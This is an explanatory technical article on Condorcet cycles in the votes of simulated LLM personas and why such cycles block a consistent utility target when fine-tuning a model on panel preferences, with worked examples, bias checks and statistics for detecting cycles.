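# Condorcet cycles when simulated personas vote on pairs of outcomes

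## What a majority cycle is and why it blocks a utility target

A majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle, is a loop of options in which each option beats the next by majority vote. For example, most voters prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, but most also prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

The problem now also comes up in training language models. A language model can answer questions in the role of many different people, and researchers can then train a second model to prefer what most of those simulated people prefer. If the simulated majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no consistent ranking fits all three verdicts, so whoever trains the second model has to decide which to overrule.

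### Votes from a panel of personas

A persona is a language model that answers as a person with a particular profile, such as a married 58-year-old electrician who lives in Ohio and votes Republican. A panel is the set of personas whose votes the researcher combines. They vote on outcomes, which are short texts that describe a state of the world, such as "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each persona sees two outcomes at a time and has to pick one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) polled such a panel, which they call a simulated citizen assembly, and fine-tuned a model on its votes.

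The pair share is the fraction of the panel that prefers one outcome in a pair to the other. The margin is the number of votes for the majority's choice minus the number for the other outcome. If 65 of 100 personas prefer A to B, the pair share of A over B is 65% and the margin is 30 votes.

One could train the second model on the pair shares, question by question, as Mazeika and colleagues did. Another option is a utility target, which gives each outcome one number that the trained model should follow in its preferences. There are good reasons to want this, most obviously that it is more compact. The main experiments in the same paper use 500 outcomes, which form 124,750 pairs, and few people would want to poll a panel on all of them. Five hundred numbers settle every pair, including those no persona saw.

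Numerical utilities also extend to gambles. Under standard expected utility theory, the value of a lottery is the average of the values of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. This requires numbers that measure how strong preferences are, which a ranking alone doesn't provide. A utility target also has the same form as what it should replace, if Mazeika and colleagues are right that a utility function already describes the choices of large language models well and that the fit improves with model size.

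### Why no numbers fit a cycle

Preferences are transitive if a preference for x over y and for y over z always comes with a preference for x over z. A utility function U assigns a number to each outcome, and U(x) > U(y) means exactly that x is preferable to y. Transitivity follows in two lines:

1. If x is preferable to y and y to z, then U(x) > U(y) and U(y) > U(z).
2. Therefore U(x) > U(z), so x is preferable to z.

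No assignment of utilities can represent a majority cycle. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the utilities would have to satisfy U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which is impossible because no number is larger than itself. The same contradiction arises in longer cycles. Giving all three outcomes the same utility doesn't work either, because equal utilities mean indifference, and the majority has a preference on every pair.

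Polling a million personas would measure the contradiction more precisely but would not remove it. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) raise the same difficulty for ranking AI agents by human votes, because a rating system that gives every agent a score forces the agents into a transitive order even when the voters' combined preferences are not transitive.

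### One hundred consistent personas

Here is a small panel that produces a cycle. The three outcomes are close to examples on the list that Mazeika and colleagues published:

- **A:** The United States implements a national carbon tax.
- **B:** Global poverty rates decline by 10%.
- **C:** The Federal Reserve raises interest rates by 2% to combat inflation.

The votes are fictional, and a real panel might well put falling poverty first by a wide margin. There are 100 personas, and each votes on all three pairs. Forty rank the outcomes A, B, C; 35 rank them B, C, A; and 25 rank them C, A, B.

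| Personas | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 35 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 25 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| **Majority** | | **A, 65 to 35** | **B, 75 to 25** | **C, 60 to 40** |
| **Margin** | | **30** | **50** | **20** |

The carbon tax beats falling poverty, falling poverty beats the rate rise, and the rate rise beats the carbon tax. None of these results is especially close.

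Each persona ranks the outcomes from best to worst and votes by that ranking on every pair. The cycle arises because each majority is made up of a different pair of groups. The 40 and the 25 prefer the carbon tax to falling poverty, the 40 and the 35 prefer falling poverty to the rate rise, and the 35 and the 25 prefer the rate rise to the carbon tax. No persona belongs to all three majorities, so none holds the cyclic preference that the panel as a whole appears to hold. If one group had 51 members, this could not happen, since that group would win every vote and its ranking would be the majority's.

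Counting the winning votes shows the same thing. Each of the 100 personas is on the winning side exactly twice, and 65 + 75 + 60 = 200. In any majority cycle of three outcomes, called a cyclic triad, a voter with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities. The three majority shares therefore add up to at most 200%, and the smallest is at most two thirds. The textbook case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses to introduce the paradox, reaches this limit, with three equal groups of voters and a two-thirds majority on every pair.

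A majority can therefore cycle even when every voter is consistent. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest language models they tested without a persona produced a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triads, but that result describes a single respondent. If the same model answers in 100 different roles, each role's ranking can be free of cycles while the majority preference still contains one.

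### What is missing when the majority cycles

A Condorcet winner is an outcome that beats every other outcome by majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) also uses this strict definition. Some authors let a Condorcet winner tie with a rival, which matters only when a panel splits exactly in half. The panel of 100 has no Condorcet winner under either definition, because the carbon tax loses to the rate rise, the rate rise loses to falling poverty, and falling poverty loses to the carbon tax.

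As a result, the order of the comparisons can decide which outcome wins, even when the votes stay the same. Say two outcomes are compared first, and the winner is then compared with the third. If the first comparison is between the carbon tax and falling poverty, the rate rise wins in the end. If it is between falling poverty and the rate rise, the carbon tax wins. If it is between the carbon tax and the rate rise, falling poverty wins.

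A cycle can also occur below the top outcome, where it is easier to miss. If all 100 personas like a fourth outcome D best, D is a Condorcet winner, and anyone who only wants to know the panel's favourite can ignore the cycle among A, B and C. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) distinguishes a cycle of three outcomes, which can leave a clear favourite, from a cycle through all the outcomes, which leaves no ranking information about the whole set. A utility target needs a number for every outcome, so a cycle lower in the list blocks it just as a cycle at the top does.

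One can still choose numbers that contradict the majority as little as possible. There are six ways to rank three outcomes without ties. In the example, the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each contradict one of the three majorities, and the other three rankings each contradict two. Counting contradicted majorities therefore leaves a tie between the first three, which are the rankings that the personas themselves hold.

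### Condorcet, Arrow and the price of an ordering

Ramon Llull (c. 1235–1315) proposed majority voting on every pair of options centuries before Condorcet described the cycle. McLean (2019), in *Precursors to Public Choice*, counts Llull among the first theorists of social choice, along with Pliny the Younger and Nicholas Cusanus. Condorcet argued for pairwise voting in his 1785 *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions* and presented the cycle in the same book. For a long time afterwards, people who worried about cycles studied how particular voting methods behaved. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow instead wrote down properties that any reasonable method should have and asked which methods have all of them.

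The answer is that none do. In the modern form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), there are five conditions, which for a panel of personas come to this:

1. The method works for any combination of consistent rankings that the personas might hold.
2. The result is always a ranking of the outcomes, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If every persona prefers x to y, the result puts x above y.
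4. The order of x and y in the result depends only on how the personas rank x against y, and not on what they think of any third outcome. The usual name for this is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
5. No single persona gets its way on every pair regardless of what the others prefer.

Arrow proved that with three or more outcomes and at least two voters, no method satisfies all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting satisfies all but the second. Livson and Prokopenko prove that any method that meets the other four conditions, not just majority voting, will produce a cycle through all the outcomes for some set of individual rankings.

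Getting a ranking from a cyclic panel therefore means dropping at least one of the conditions. Dropping the fifth means listening to one persona, which makes polling the other 99 pointless. Dropping the third means ignoring even unanimous votes, and the methods this allows are hardly better. For example, one of them returns a ranking that somebody fixed before the vote.

The second condition has drawn more serious criticism. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied to groups a standard of rationality meant for individuals, and that a group, unlike a person, need not be consistent. This seems fair as a point about electorates, but it has much less force here, because a utility target is meant to give a single model consistent preferences and can't be defined without an ordering.

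The first condition can fail harmlessly if the personas' rankings are similar enough. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles cannot arise when an odd number of voters judge all the options along one common scale, each liking options less as they move away from a favourite point in either direction. On such a scale, no voter ranks the middle one of any three options last. In the panel of 100, each outcome is the last choice of at least 25 personas, so no common scale fits. Whether one fits depends on how the personas vote, which the researcher does not choose.

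That leaves independence, which a method has to break if it keeps the other four conditions. The three methods in common use for resolving a cycle (Kemeny's rule, Copeland's rule and the random-utility fit) all break it. Suppose a method resolves the cycle in the example by ranking the outcomes A, B, C. It then places the carbon tax (A) above the rate rise (C), against a majority of 60 to 40. Now let every persona move falling poverty (B) to the bottom of its list and change nothing else. Sixty personas rank C, A, B and 40 rank A, C, B. The cycle is gone, and a method that follows the majority wherever it can will return C, A, B. The rate rise is now above the carbon tax, although no persona has changed how it ranks the two. The same construction works whichever of the three majorities the method overrules.

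Opinions differ on how bad this is. Gerry Mackie has argued that "irrelevant" is a loaded word for the third option, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with the American election of 2000. Voters' opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, might have some bearing on whether the public preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush. Similarly, the personas' views on poverty might be evidence of how they weigh a carbon tax against interest rates. But a researcher who compares two numbers in a utility target will naturally read the gap between them as the panel's view of those two outcomes, and that reading is no longer safe once a method has broken a cycle.

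Arrow's theorem is about all the rankings that voters might hold, so it does not imply that any particular panel has a cycle. If a panel's majority votes contain no cycle and no ties, they form a ranking, and the researcher can assign numbers in that order without overruling any majority.

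## Collecting persona votes so that a cycle can be recognised

To tell whether a panel's majorities form a ranking or a cycle, a researcher needs votes on all three pairs of a triad. It also matters a good deal who cast those votes. The simulated citizen assembly of Mazeika and colleagues is a useful first case because it covers every step from persona votes to a retrained model, and a cycle could go unnoticed through all of them.

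### The simulated citizen assembly

Mazeika and colleagues built 12,746 questions from 373 outcomes, with two outcomes in each question. For every question, they drew six profiles from the 2023 American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs yearly. A profile gives a person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. They then assigned each profile a party at random, with equal chances of Democrat and Republican.

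Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, cast one vote for each profile. The prompt included instructions to keep to that person's biases and beliefs and to speak with a matching accent. It also included instructions for Democratic personas not to assume far-left views and for Republican personas not to assume moderate ones, which moves the Democrats towards the centre and the Republicans away from it. There are no independents, and a persona's party is unrelated to its state or income. That may be good enough for a proof of concept, which is what Mazeika and colleagues call the experiment, but a cycle among these personas might not exist among Americans.

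The six votes give a pair share p for each question, and p became the training label for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities with which the model picks each outcome, its loss on the question is

−p log P(x) − (1 − p) log P(y)

The first loss term is lowest when P(x), the model's probability of picking x, equals p, the share of votes for x, so a vote of 4 to 2 trains the model to pick x two thirds of the time. A second loss term penalises changes in the model's internal activations on ordinary instruction-following text, to preserve its other abilities.

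Training used 10,196 of the questions, and the other 2,550 served as a test. The model agreed with the panel's majority on 73.2% of the test questions before training and 90.6% afterwards. Each outcome appears in about 55 training questions on average, so the test mostly combines familiar outcomes into new pairs and provides little evidence about outcomes the model has never seen.

### How a cycle gets through

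The loss has a separate term for each question, and no term connects three questions about the same three outcomes. If the training data included the example's panel of 100, the labels would be its pair shares of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.60. A model can match all three exactly, which would give it the lowest possible loss and the panel's cyclic preference.

The accuracy score would not reveal the cycle either. On a cyclic triad, a model that copies the cycle agrees with all three majorities, although no utility function describes its preferences. It therefore scores higher than a model with consistent utilities, which can agree with at most two.

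Cycles in the majority votes are no objection to the method if the aim is to reproduce the panel's votes, but Mazeika and colleagues describe the aim as rewriting the model's utilities. They train on the votes without first ranking the outcomes, and estimate utilities only afterwards, by fitting a Thurstonian model (a type of random-utility model) to the retrained model's answers. By then a cycle would just look like a somewhat worse fit. The high accuracy on new pairs suggests that the majorities mostly follow a common order, but there could still be quite a few cycles.

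### Fixed and fresh panels

The assembly uses a fresh panel for every question. Each of the 76,476 votes comes from a separate draw from the census data, so no small group of personas decides everything. This is a good way to estimate opinion on a single pair.

Using a separate panel for each pair is a bad design for recognising a cycle. The votes on a triad come from three panels, or 18 personas, and no persona answers all three questions, so the researcher never observes a persona's full ranking. Suppose the three panels vote 5 to 1, 5 to 1 and 4 to 2, and the winners form a cycle. The winning shares add up to 233%, but a single panel of consistent personas can't produce a cycle with a total above 200%. The three panels may have contained different sorts of people, or some of the personas may have been inconsistent, and the researcher can't tell which from the votes. With only six votes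 per pair, chance alone can also turn a clear ranking into a cycle.

Larger fresh panels would make it less likely that an apparent cycle was due to chance. With 1,000 personas per pair, each pair share would usually be within about three percentage points of its true value, and a cycle as clear as the one in the example would almost certainly be real. But we still would not know whether it came from disagreement between consistent personas.

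With a fixed panel, the researcher can record each persona's answer on every pair. Ma and colleagues keep votes separate in this way in a three-voter example, giving each voter a table of wins and losses and averaging only at the end. If every persona is consistent, a cycle in a fixed panel's votes is a fact about that panel. Another hundred profiles might not produce a cycle, but this is the ordinary problem of whether a sample represents a population, and a second fixed panel can test it.

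A large fixed panel can vote on fewer pairs with the same number of votes. Six fixed personas would be a bad choice, because any four of them could decide all 12,746 questions. With the same 76,476 votes, a fixed panel of 100 could vote once on each of 764 pairs, enough to cover every pair among 39 outcomes.

### Ties

Any panel with an even number of personas can tie, and small ones often do. When opinion is evenly divided, six personas split 3 to 3 in 20 of 64 cases, or 31% of the time. If panels of six were drawn repeatedly from a large population whose vote shares on each pair matched those in the example, the three pairs would tie in 24%, 13% and 28% of draws. At least one pair would tie in slightly more than half of the draws.

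A tie causes no problem as a training label, because a pair share of 0.5 is as valid as any other, but it complicates the search for cycles. Suppose the carbon tax beats falling poverty, falling poverty beats the rate rise, and the rate rise ties with the carbon tax. This is not a majority cycle, but no utility function fits it either, because the two wins put the carbon tax above the rate rise and the tie makes them equal. Breaking the tie with a coin toss would create a cycle half the time, so it is better to record it as a tie.

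Mazeika and colleagues measure accuracy against the panel's majority and do not explain how they label a 3 to 3 split. If they left out ties, the 90.6% accuracy covers only questions with a majority. If they picked the winner of each tie at random, even a perfect model would miss half of the ties on average, so 90.6% would understate the model's accuracy on the other questions.

An odd number of personas prevents ties as long as each persona picks a side. *The Order Effect* (2025), which tested whether swapping the order of two answers changes how models compare them, also allowed "No Preference" as a reply. Letting personas give this reply seems fairer to those with no opinion, but it makes ties possible even when the number of personas is odd. A forced choice can also reveal indifference if one asks every question twice.

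### Asking in both orders

When a model has to choose between two options it likes equally, it sometimes picks the same letter whatever the letter stands for. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it picked option A in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car in both. They conclude that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always picking A. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same with B. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and it made their fitted utility models much better at predicting held-out answers.

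The order of the options also biases newer models. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to choose between two baby names, two numbers or two invented city names, with every pair in both orders and in 50 wordings. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first baby name 82% of the time. GPT-5 Mini picked the first baby name 51% of the time but the first city name only 39% of the time. The bias depends on both the model and the subject, so a single measurement can't be used to correct for it in every case.

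The order of the options probably matters less for outcomes such as poverty or an asteroid impact than for invented cities, about which few models can have strong preferences. But it can still affect the votes of personas. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), models given persona descriptions judged pairs of summaries and pairs of image captions. Depending on the persona, the verdict changed with the order in 14.4% to 28.8% of the summary comparisons and 17.0% to 30.0% of the caption comparisons.

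At that rate, position alone can produce a cycle. A different panel of 100 might have 40 personas who rank the outcomes A, B, C and 30 who rank them C, B, A. The other 30 don't care and always pick the option that comes first.

| Listed first | Listed second | Votes in this order only | Votes averaged over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax (A) | Falling poverty (B) | A, 70 to 30 | A, 55 to 45 |
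| Falling poverty (B) | Rate rise (C) | B, 70 to 30 | B, 55 to 45 |
| Rate rise (C) | Carbon tax (A) | C, 60 to 40 | A, 55 to 45 |

The panel's majorities form a cycle with comfortable margins when each pair is shown in only one order, but they form the ranking A, B, C when each pair is shown in both orders. A larger panel would not have removed the cycle, because the same share of personas would have made the same mistake.

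If the researcher picks one order per pair at random, a quarter of all triads get this circular arrangement. Always putting the outcome with the lower list number first avoids it, but then a preference for the first option pushes every majority towards the list order and can hide a real cycle.

In their main experiments, Mazeika and colleagues asked each pair 20 times, ten in each order. They don't say whether the assembly saw both orders, but it probably did. Their default number of pairs for N outcomes is 2N log₂ N, which is 6,373 for 373 outcomes, and the assembly was asked exactly twice that many questions, 12,746. However, each question got its own six profiles, so a persona that answered a pair in one order would not have answered it in the other. The order bias would cancel on average, but the votes would not show which personas were indifferent.

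Asking the same persona about a pair in both orders is more informative. If it picks the same outcome both times, that outcome gets one vote. If its answers conflict, each outcome gets half a vote. *The Missing Coefficients* records order-dependent answers separately from declared ties, which is worth copying because a panel's answers provide little information about the pair if they mostly depend on order.

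### Checking each persona

A fixed panel only helps if its members are consistent. The pair shares can't show this, and the running example is a good illustration. Here are 100 other personas that produce exactly the same votes:

| Personas | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 25 | C, B, A | B | C | C |
| 10 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 25 | none | A | B | C |
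| **Majority** | | **A, 65 to 35** | **B, 75 to 25** | **C, 60 to 40** |

The last 25 personas prefer the carbon tax to falling poverty, falling poverty to the rate rise, and the rate rise to the carbon tax. Without them the cycle disappears, because the carbon tax beats both falling poverty and the rate rise by 40 to 35, and falling poverty beats the rate rise by 50 to 25. The cycle in this panel comes entirely from 25 inconsistent personas, whereas the one in the original panel came from disagreement between consistent personas. Both panels have the same pair shares, so someone who kept only those could not tell the panels apart.

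A persona's votes may be inconsistent because its profile leaves so much out. A census profile with a party attached gives eight facts about a person, none of them about the Federal Reserve. The model has to make up the rest each time, and may do so differently.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found something similar in single models. They had seven open-weight models compare all pairs of 50 items, in both orders and four wordings, on subjects from city populations to whom a runaway car should hit. If a model has one ranking plus independent noise, and picks x over y and y over z at least half the time each, it should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule by more than sampling noise could explain, and they still did when the wording and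 order stayed fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model switches between several orderings, each of them consistent. They admit that nothing outside the votes confirms these orderings yet. They also tested single models, not panels of personas, and a good profile might hold a model to one ordering. If it doesn't, the persona acts like a small panel in which each ordering is a voter, so its majority votes can form a cycle. Asking it the same question more often would then measure the cycle more precisely but not remove it.

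The natural check is to count how many triads each persona answers cyclically. A persona that answers by coin toss gives cyclic answers in 25% of triads, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. A good persona should be far below that. A persona can repeat a cyclic set of answers perfectly, so getting the same answers on a second run does not show that they are free of cycles. When *The Missing Coefficients* repeated 451 summary comparisons about thirteen hours later, the verdicts agreed closely, but rewording the persona descriptions still removed one of six preference reversals.

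All pairs should use the same question wording, so that a difference in phrasing can't create a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues found that rephrasing the question barely changed the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whereas Blumer and colleagues found that near-identical wordings could shift the choice. The two results are compatible if wording matters mainly when the options are about equally appealing, which is usually true of two baby names but not of a kayak and an asteroid impact.

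Dropping the inconsistent personas changes who is on the panel. If they are mostly the older personas, for example, the panel gets younger. It is safer to set a consistency cut-off before the vote and to report the majorities both with and without the personas who fail it.

### Rankings or pairs

Asking each persona for its full ranking would be simpler, because one answer covers the whole list. A ranking contains no cycle, so any majority cycle must come from disagreement between personas.

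Asking a persona for a full ranking forces its answers to be consistent, so the ranking can't be used to check whether its preferences are. A persona with no settled view will still return a list. Position effects also become harder to remove, because a pair has two possible orders while a list of ten outcomes has more than 3.6 million. A persona's ranking may also not match its votes on pairs, and the trained model will have to answer in pairs. *LLM Voting* (2024) compared language models with human voters in an experiment on participatory budgeting, where residents vote on public projects, and found that the models and humans differed in how consistent they were across voting methods.

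A halfway option is to run a sorting algorithm on the list, with each persona making the pairwise comparisons. Forty outcomes then take fewer than 200 comparisons per persona instead of 780. But the algorithm saves comparisons by relying on transitive preferences, so it skips many comparisons that could reveal a cycle.

Pairwise votes are a better main format than rankings. Rankings are useful afterwards, for the few triads where the majorities cycle. Three outcomes can be listed in only six orders, so one can show each persona all six lists, ask it to rank the outcomes each time, and compare the rankings with its pairwise votes.

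### How many triads the votes cover

A cyclic triad can be detected only if the panel votes on all three of its pairs. The 373 outcomes form 69,378 pairs and about 8.6 million triads. If the 12,746 questions are all different pairs, they cover 18% of the pairs. Under uniform sampling, the chance that all three pairs in a triad are covered is 0.184³, or 0.6%, which gives about 53,000 triads. If the questions are instead 6,373 pairs, each asked in both orders, they cover 9% of the pairs and only about 6,650 complete triads, so in either case more than 99% of the triads can't be checked.

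The true number could be higher, since the pairs may not have been sampled uniformly. When Mazeika and colleagues fit utilities to a single model, they favour pairs whose estimated utilities are close. A sample chosen this way would contain more complete triads among outcomes of similar value. For the assembly, they say only that they took a subsample of all pairs.

A sparse sample of pairs makes sense for estimating one number per outcome, because each outcome still appears in dozens of pairs, but it wastes most of the votes when the goal is to find cycles. Almost the same number of questions, 12,720, would cover every pair among 160 outcomes, and therefore all 669,920 triads.

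### A procedure and its cost

For a list of 40 outcomes and a panel of 101 personas, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Choose the 40 outcomes before any voting. Picking those that look close in a trial run will turn up more cycles, but the rate will then not apply to outcomes in general.
2. Draw 101 profiles and keep them for every pair. The odd number makes ties rarer, although order-dependent answers can bring them back.
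3. Ask each persona about all 780 pairs in both orders, with the same wording and a low temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are). Start a new conversation for every question, so that a persona can't copy its earlier answers.
4. Save every answer with its persona, pair and order. Count conflicting answers as half a vote for each side, and leave ties as ties.
5. Count the cyclic triads of each persona and apply the cut-off.
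6. If a majority cycle remains, repeat its three pairs in a second wording and ask each persona to rank the three outcomes.

With n outcomes and K personas, step 3 takes n(n − 1)K queries, because each persona votes on each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs in both orders. Here that is 157,560 queries, about twice the number of votes in the assembly. These queries cover all 9,880 triads for every persona, and the consistency check needs no more. Step 6 adds 606 queries per cyclic triad for the second wording and another 606 for the rankings in all six orders.

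The number of queries grows with the square of the number of outcomes. The same panel would need about 14 million queries for all 373 outcomes, so a list that long would require using a smaller panel or leaving some triads unchecked.

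## Counting cycles and separating them from sampling noise

Once a panel has voted on every pair, counting its majority cycles is easy, but it is harder to tell how much they matter and whether a second panel would reproduce them. One close vote can create dozens of cyclic triads, and with six votes per pair, sampling noise can produce a cycle even if the population has a consistent ranking.

### Four measures of cyclicity

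The measures below are simplest when no pair of outcomes is tied. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) assumes an odd number of voters for this reason.

One measure is whether a Condorcet winner exists, which takes few comparisons to check. A single pass through the list compares the first two outcomes, then the winner with the third, and so on. Every outcome except the final winner has then lost at least once, so only the final winner can be a Condorcet winner, and it still has to be compared with the outcomes it hasn't met. For 40 outcomes, this takes at most 77 comparisons instead of 780. But a Condorcet winner can exist however many cycles there are among the other outcomes, which is why *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) defines a Condorcet winner and a transitive result separately.

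The share of cyclic triads measures how far the whole list is from a ranking. If there are n outcomes and outcome i beats w_i of the others, the number of cyclic triads is

C(n, 3) − Σ C(w_i, 2)

Here C(n, 3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 is the number of triads, and C(w, 2) = w(w − 1)/2 is the number of pairs among w outcomes. A transitive triad has exactly one outcome that beats the other two, and a cyclic triad has none. An outcome with w wins beats both other outcomes in C(w, 2) triads, so the sum counts each transitive triad once. In the running example, each outcome has one win, and the formula gives 1 − 0 = 1. If we add a fourth outcome D that beats the other three, the wins are 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the formula gives 4 − 3 = 1.

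If a coin toss decided every majority, a quarter of all triads would be cyclic on average. The maximum number of cyclic triads for an even number n of outcomes is n(n² − 4)/24, which for 40 outcomes is 2,660 of the 9,880 triads, or 27%. A share near one quarter therefore means that the majorities contain almost no ranking information. Kendall and Smith turned the count into a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the count to its maximum. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applies this coefficient to language models.

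The share is also easy to estimate when some pairs are missing. If the researcher chose the pairs at random, the share among complete triads is an unbiased estimate for the whole list. Pokharel and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 30 items, and the average estimate remained accurate even with only 20% of the pairs. The estimate would probably be too high if the sample favoured pairs of outcomes with similar utility, as it does when Mazeika and colleagues study a single model, because those pairs are the most likely to be in a cycle.

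The share of triads that are cyclic depends on the list as well as the voters. Pokharel and colleagues show that in a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced scores, the share shrinks roughly as 1/n² for a list of n items, because most triads in a long list contain items that are far apart. They then had three small language models decide which homeless households or emergency patients should have priority, and the share stayed about the same as the number of cases grew. They take this as a sign that the models behave differently from Bradley-Terry. But they varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets of the same data, and a random subset has the same expected share as the full set, whatever produced the comparisons.

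Another measure sorts the outcomes into groups linked by cycles, known in graph theory as strongly connected components. Two outcomes belong to the same group if a chain of majority wins leads from each to the other. An outcome in no cycle is a group of its own. If there are no ties, the groups form a ranking, and each outcome beats every outcome in the lower groups. The researcher can then see which part of the order is settled. In the example with D, D is alone in the top group, and the carbon tax, falling poverty and the rate rise form the group below it.

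Group size can make a small problem look large. Suppose 40 outcomes form a perfect ranking, except that the last beats the first by 51 votes to 49. All 40 are in one group, although only 38 triads are cyclic and reversing that one close result would restore the ranking.

The least total margin to overturn avoids this. It is the smallest sum of margins that must be reversed to remove every cycle. In the running example it is 20 votes, the margin of the rate rise over the carbon tax. It is the only one of the four measures that accounts for the size of the majorities, and it comes closest to measuring what is lost by using a utility target. Kemeny's rule finds it for longer lists.

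| Majorities | Condorcet winner | Cyclic triads | Largest group | Least margin to overturn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | none | 1 of 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Running example with D on top | D | 1 of 4 | 3 | 20 |
| 40 outcomes, last beats first 51 to 49 | none | 38 of 9,880 | 40 | 2 |

### False cycles from six votes

Suppose that the population ranks three outcomes x, y, z, and that 60% prefer the better outcome in every pair. With six fresh voters per pair, the chances on each pair are:

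- Right majority: 0.6⁶ + 6 × 0.6⁵ × 0.4 + 15 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4² = 0.544
- Tie: 20 × 0.6³ × 0.4³ = 0.276
- Wrong majority: 15 × 0.6² × 0.4⁴ + 6 × 0.6 × 0.4⁵ + 0.4⁶ = 0.179

The triad looks cyclic in two cases. Either x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, which takes two right majorities and a wrong one, or all three results are the other way round. Because different voters decide each pair, the probabilities multiply:

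0.544² × 0.179 + 0.179² × 0.544 = 0.071

So about 7% of such triads look cyclic although none of them is. If a coin toss breaks ties, each pair comes out right with probability 0.683 and wrong with probability 0.317. The probabilities of the two cases then add up to 0.683 × 0.317, or 22%, not far below the 25% for pure chance. With coin tosses, the sixth voter doesn't make the right result more likely, since five voters also have a 68.3% chance of the right majority.

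A 60% majority on every pair is a fairly hard case. If the shares follow a Bradley-Terry model and 60% prefer x to y and y to z, then 69% prefer x to z, and the false-cycle rate with ties left as ties is 4.6% instead of 7.1%. Larger panels help too, but more slowly than one might expect. With an odd number of fresh voters and 60% on every pair again:

| Voters per pair | Right majority on a pair | Transitive triad looks cyclic |
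|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 22% |
| 11 | 75% | 19% |
| 25 | 85% | 13% |
| 51 | 93% | 7% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Small panels also miss real cycles. If the population's shares are 65%, 75% and 60%, as in the running example, six fresh voters per pair would reproduce all three majorities only 29% of the time.

A fixed panel of consistent personas produces far fewer false cycles. With six personas, a cycle needs three majorities of at least four votes each, and each persona can cast at most two of those twelve votes. The panel cycles only if exactly two personas hold each of the rankings x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, or exactly two hold each of the reverse rankings. If 60% of the population prefer the better outcome in each pair, fewer than 0.6% of panels cycle, however the rankings are distributed. The six personas still get any single pair wrong 18% of the time, so a small fixed panel can easily rank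 the outcomes wrongly without producing a cycle.

### How large a panel needs to be

An observed share of 60% excludes an even split at 95% confidence if its margin of error is no more than ten percentage points. The usual approximation for the margin of error with n voters is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), which gives

n = 0.25 × (1.96/0.1)² ≈ 96

The number of voters needed grows quickly as the vote gets closer. A 75% share needs about 15 voters, a 55% share about 384, and a 52% share about 2,400. The running example's closest majority, 60 of 100, just meets this requirement. An exact binomial calculation is slightly stricter and gives a 5.7% chance of a split at least that uneven when opinion is evenly divided.

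A triad is cyclic only if all three majorities are real, so the evidence for a cycle is as strong as the evidence for its weakest majority. With a fixed panel, one can test the whole triad at once by repeatedly drawing 100 personas from the panel at random, allowing repeats, keeping each persona's three votes together, and checking whether the cycle remains. In the running example, the cycle remains when each of the three groups has fewer than 50 personas, which happens in about 97% of draws.

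That is good evidence for a triad picked in advance, but much weaker evidence for the most striking of the 9,880 triads among 40 outcomes. If 1% of transitive triads looked cyclic by chance, there could be nearly 100 false cycles. To guard against this, one can look for cycles in half of the personas and test them in the other half. To judge the total number of cycles, one can simulate votes from a ranking, with the same panel size and similar pair shares, and compare the number of cyclic triads with the number in the personas' votes.

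Part of the noise can be avoided by reading the probability a language model assigns to each possible answer instead of sampling answers. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) did this for 20 models in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*. Doing the same for each persona would remove the randomness of its answers, but not the randomness in which personas are on the panel.

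### The triad sum check

A fixed panel also allows a check that involves no sampling theory. As the first section showed, a consistent persona can agree with at most two of the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A". It must also agree with at least one. If p(AB) is the share of the panel that prefers A to B, then

1 ≤ p(AB) + p(BC) + p(CA) ≤ 2

A cyclic triad with all three majorities above two thirds would break the upper limit. The running example, at exactly 2, just meets it.

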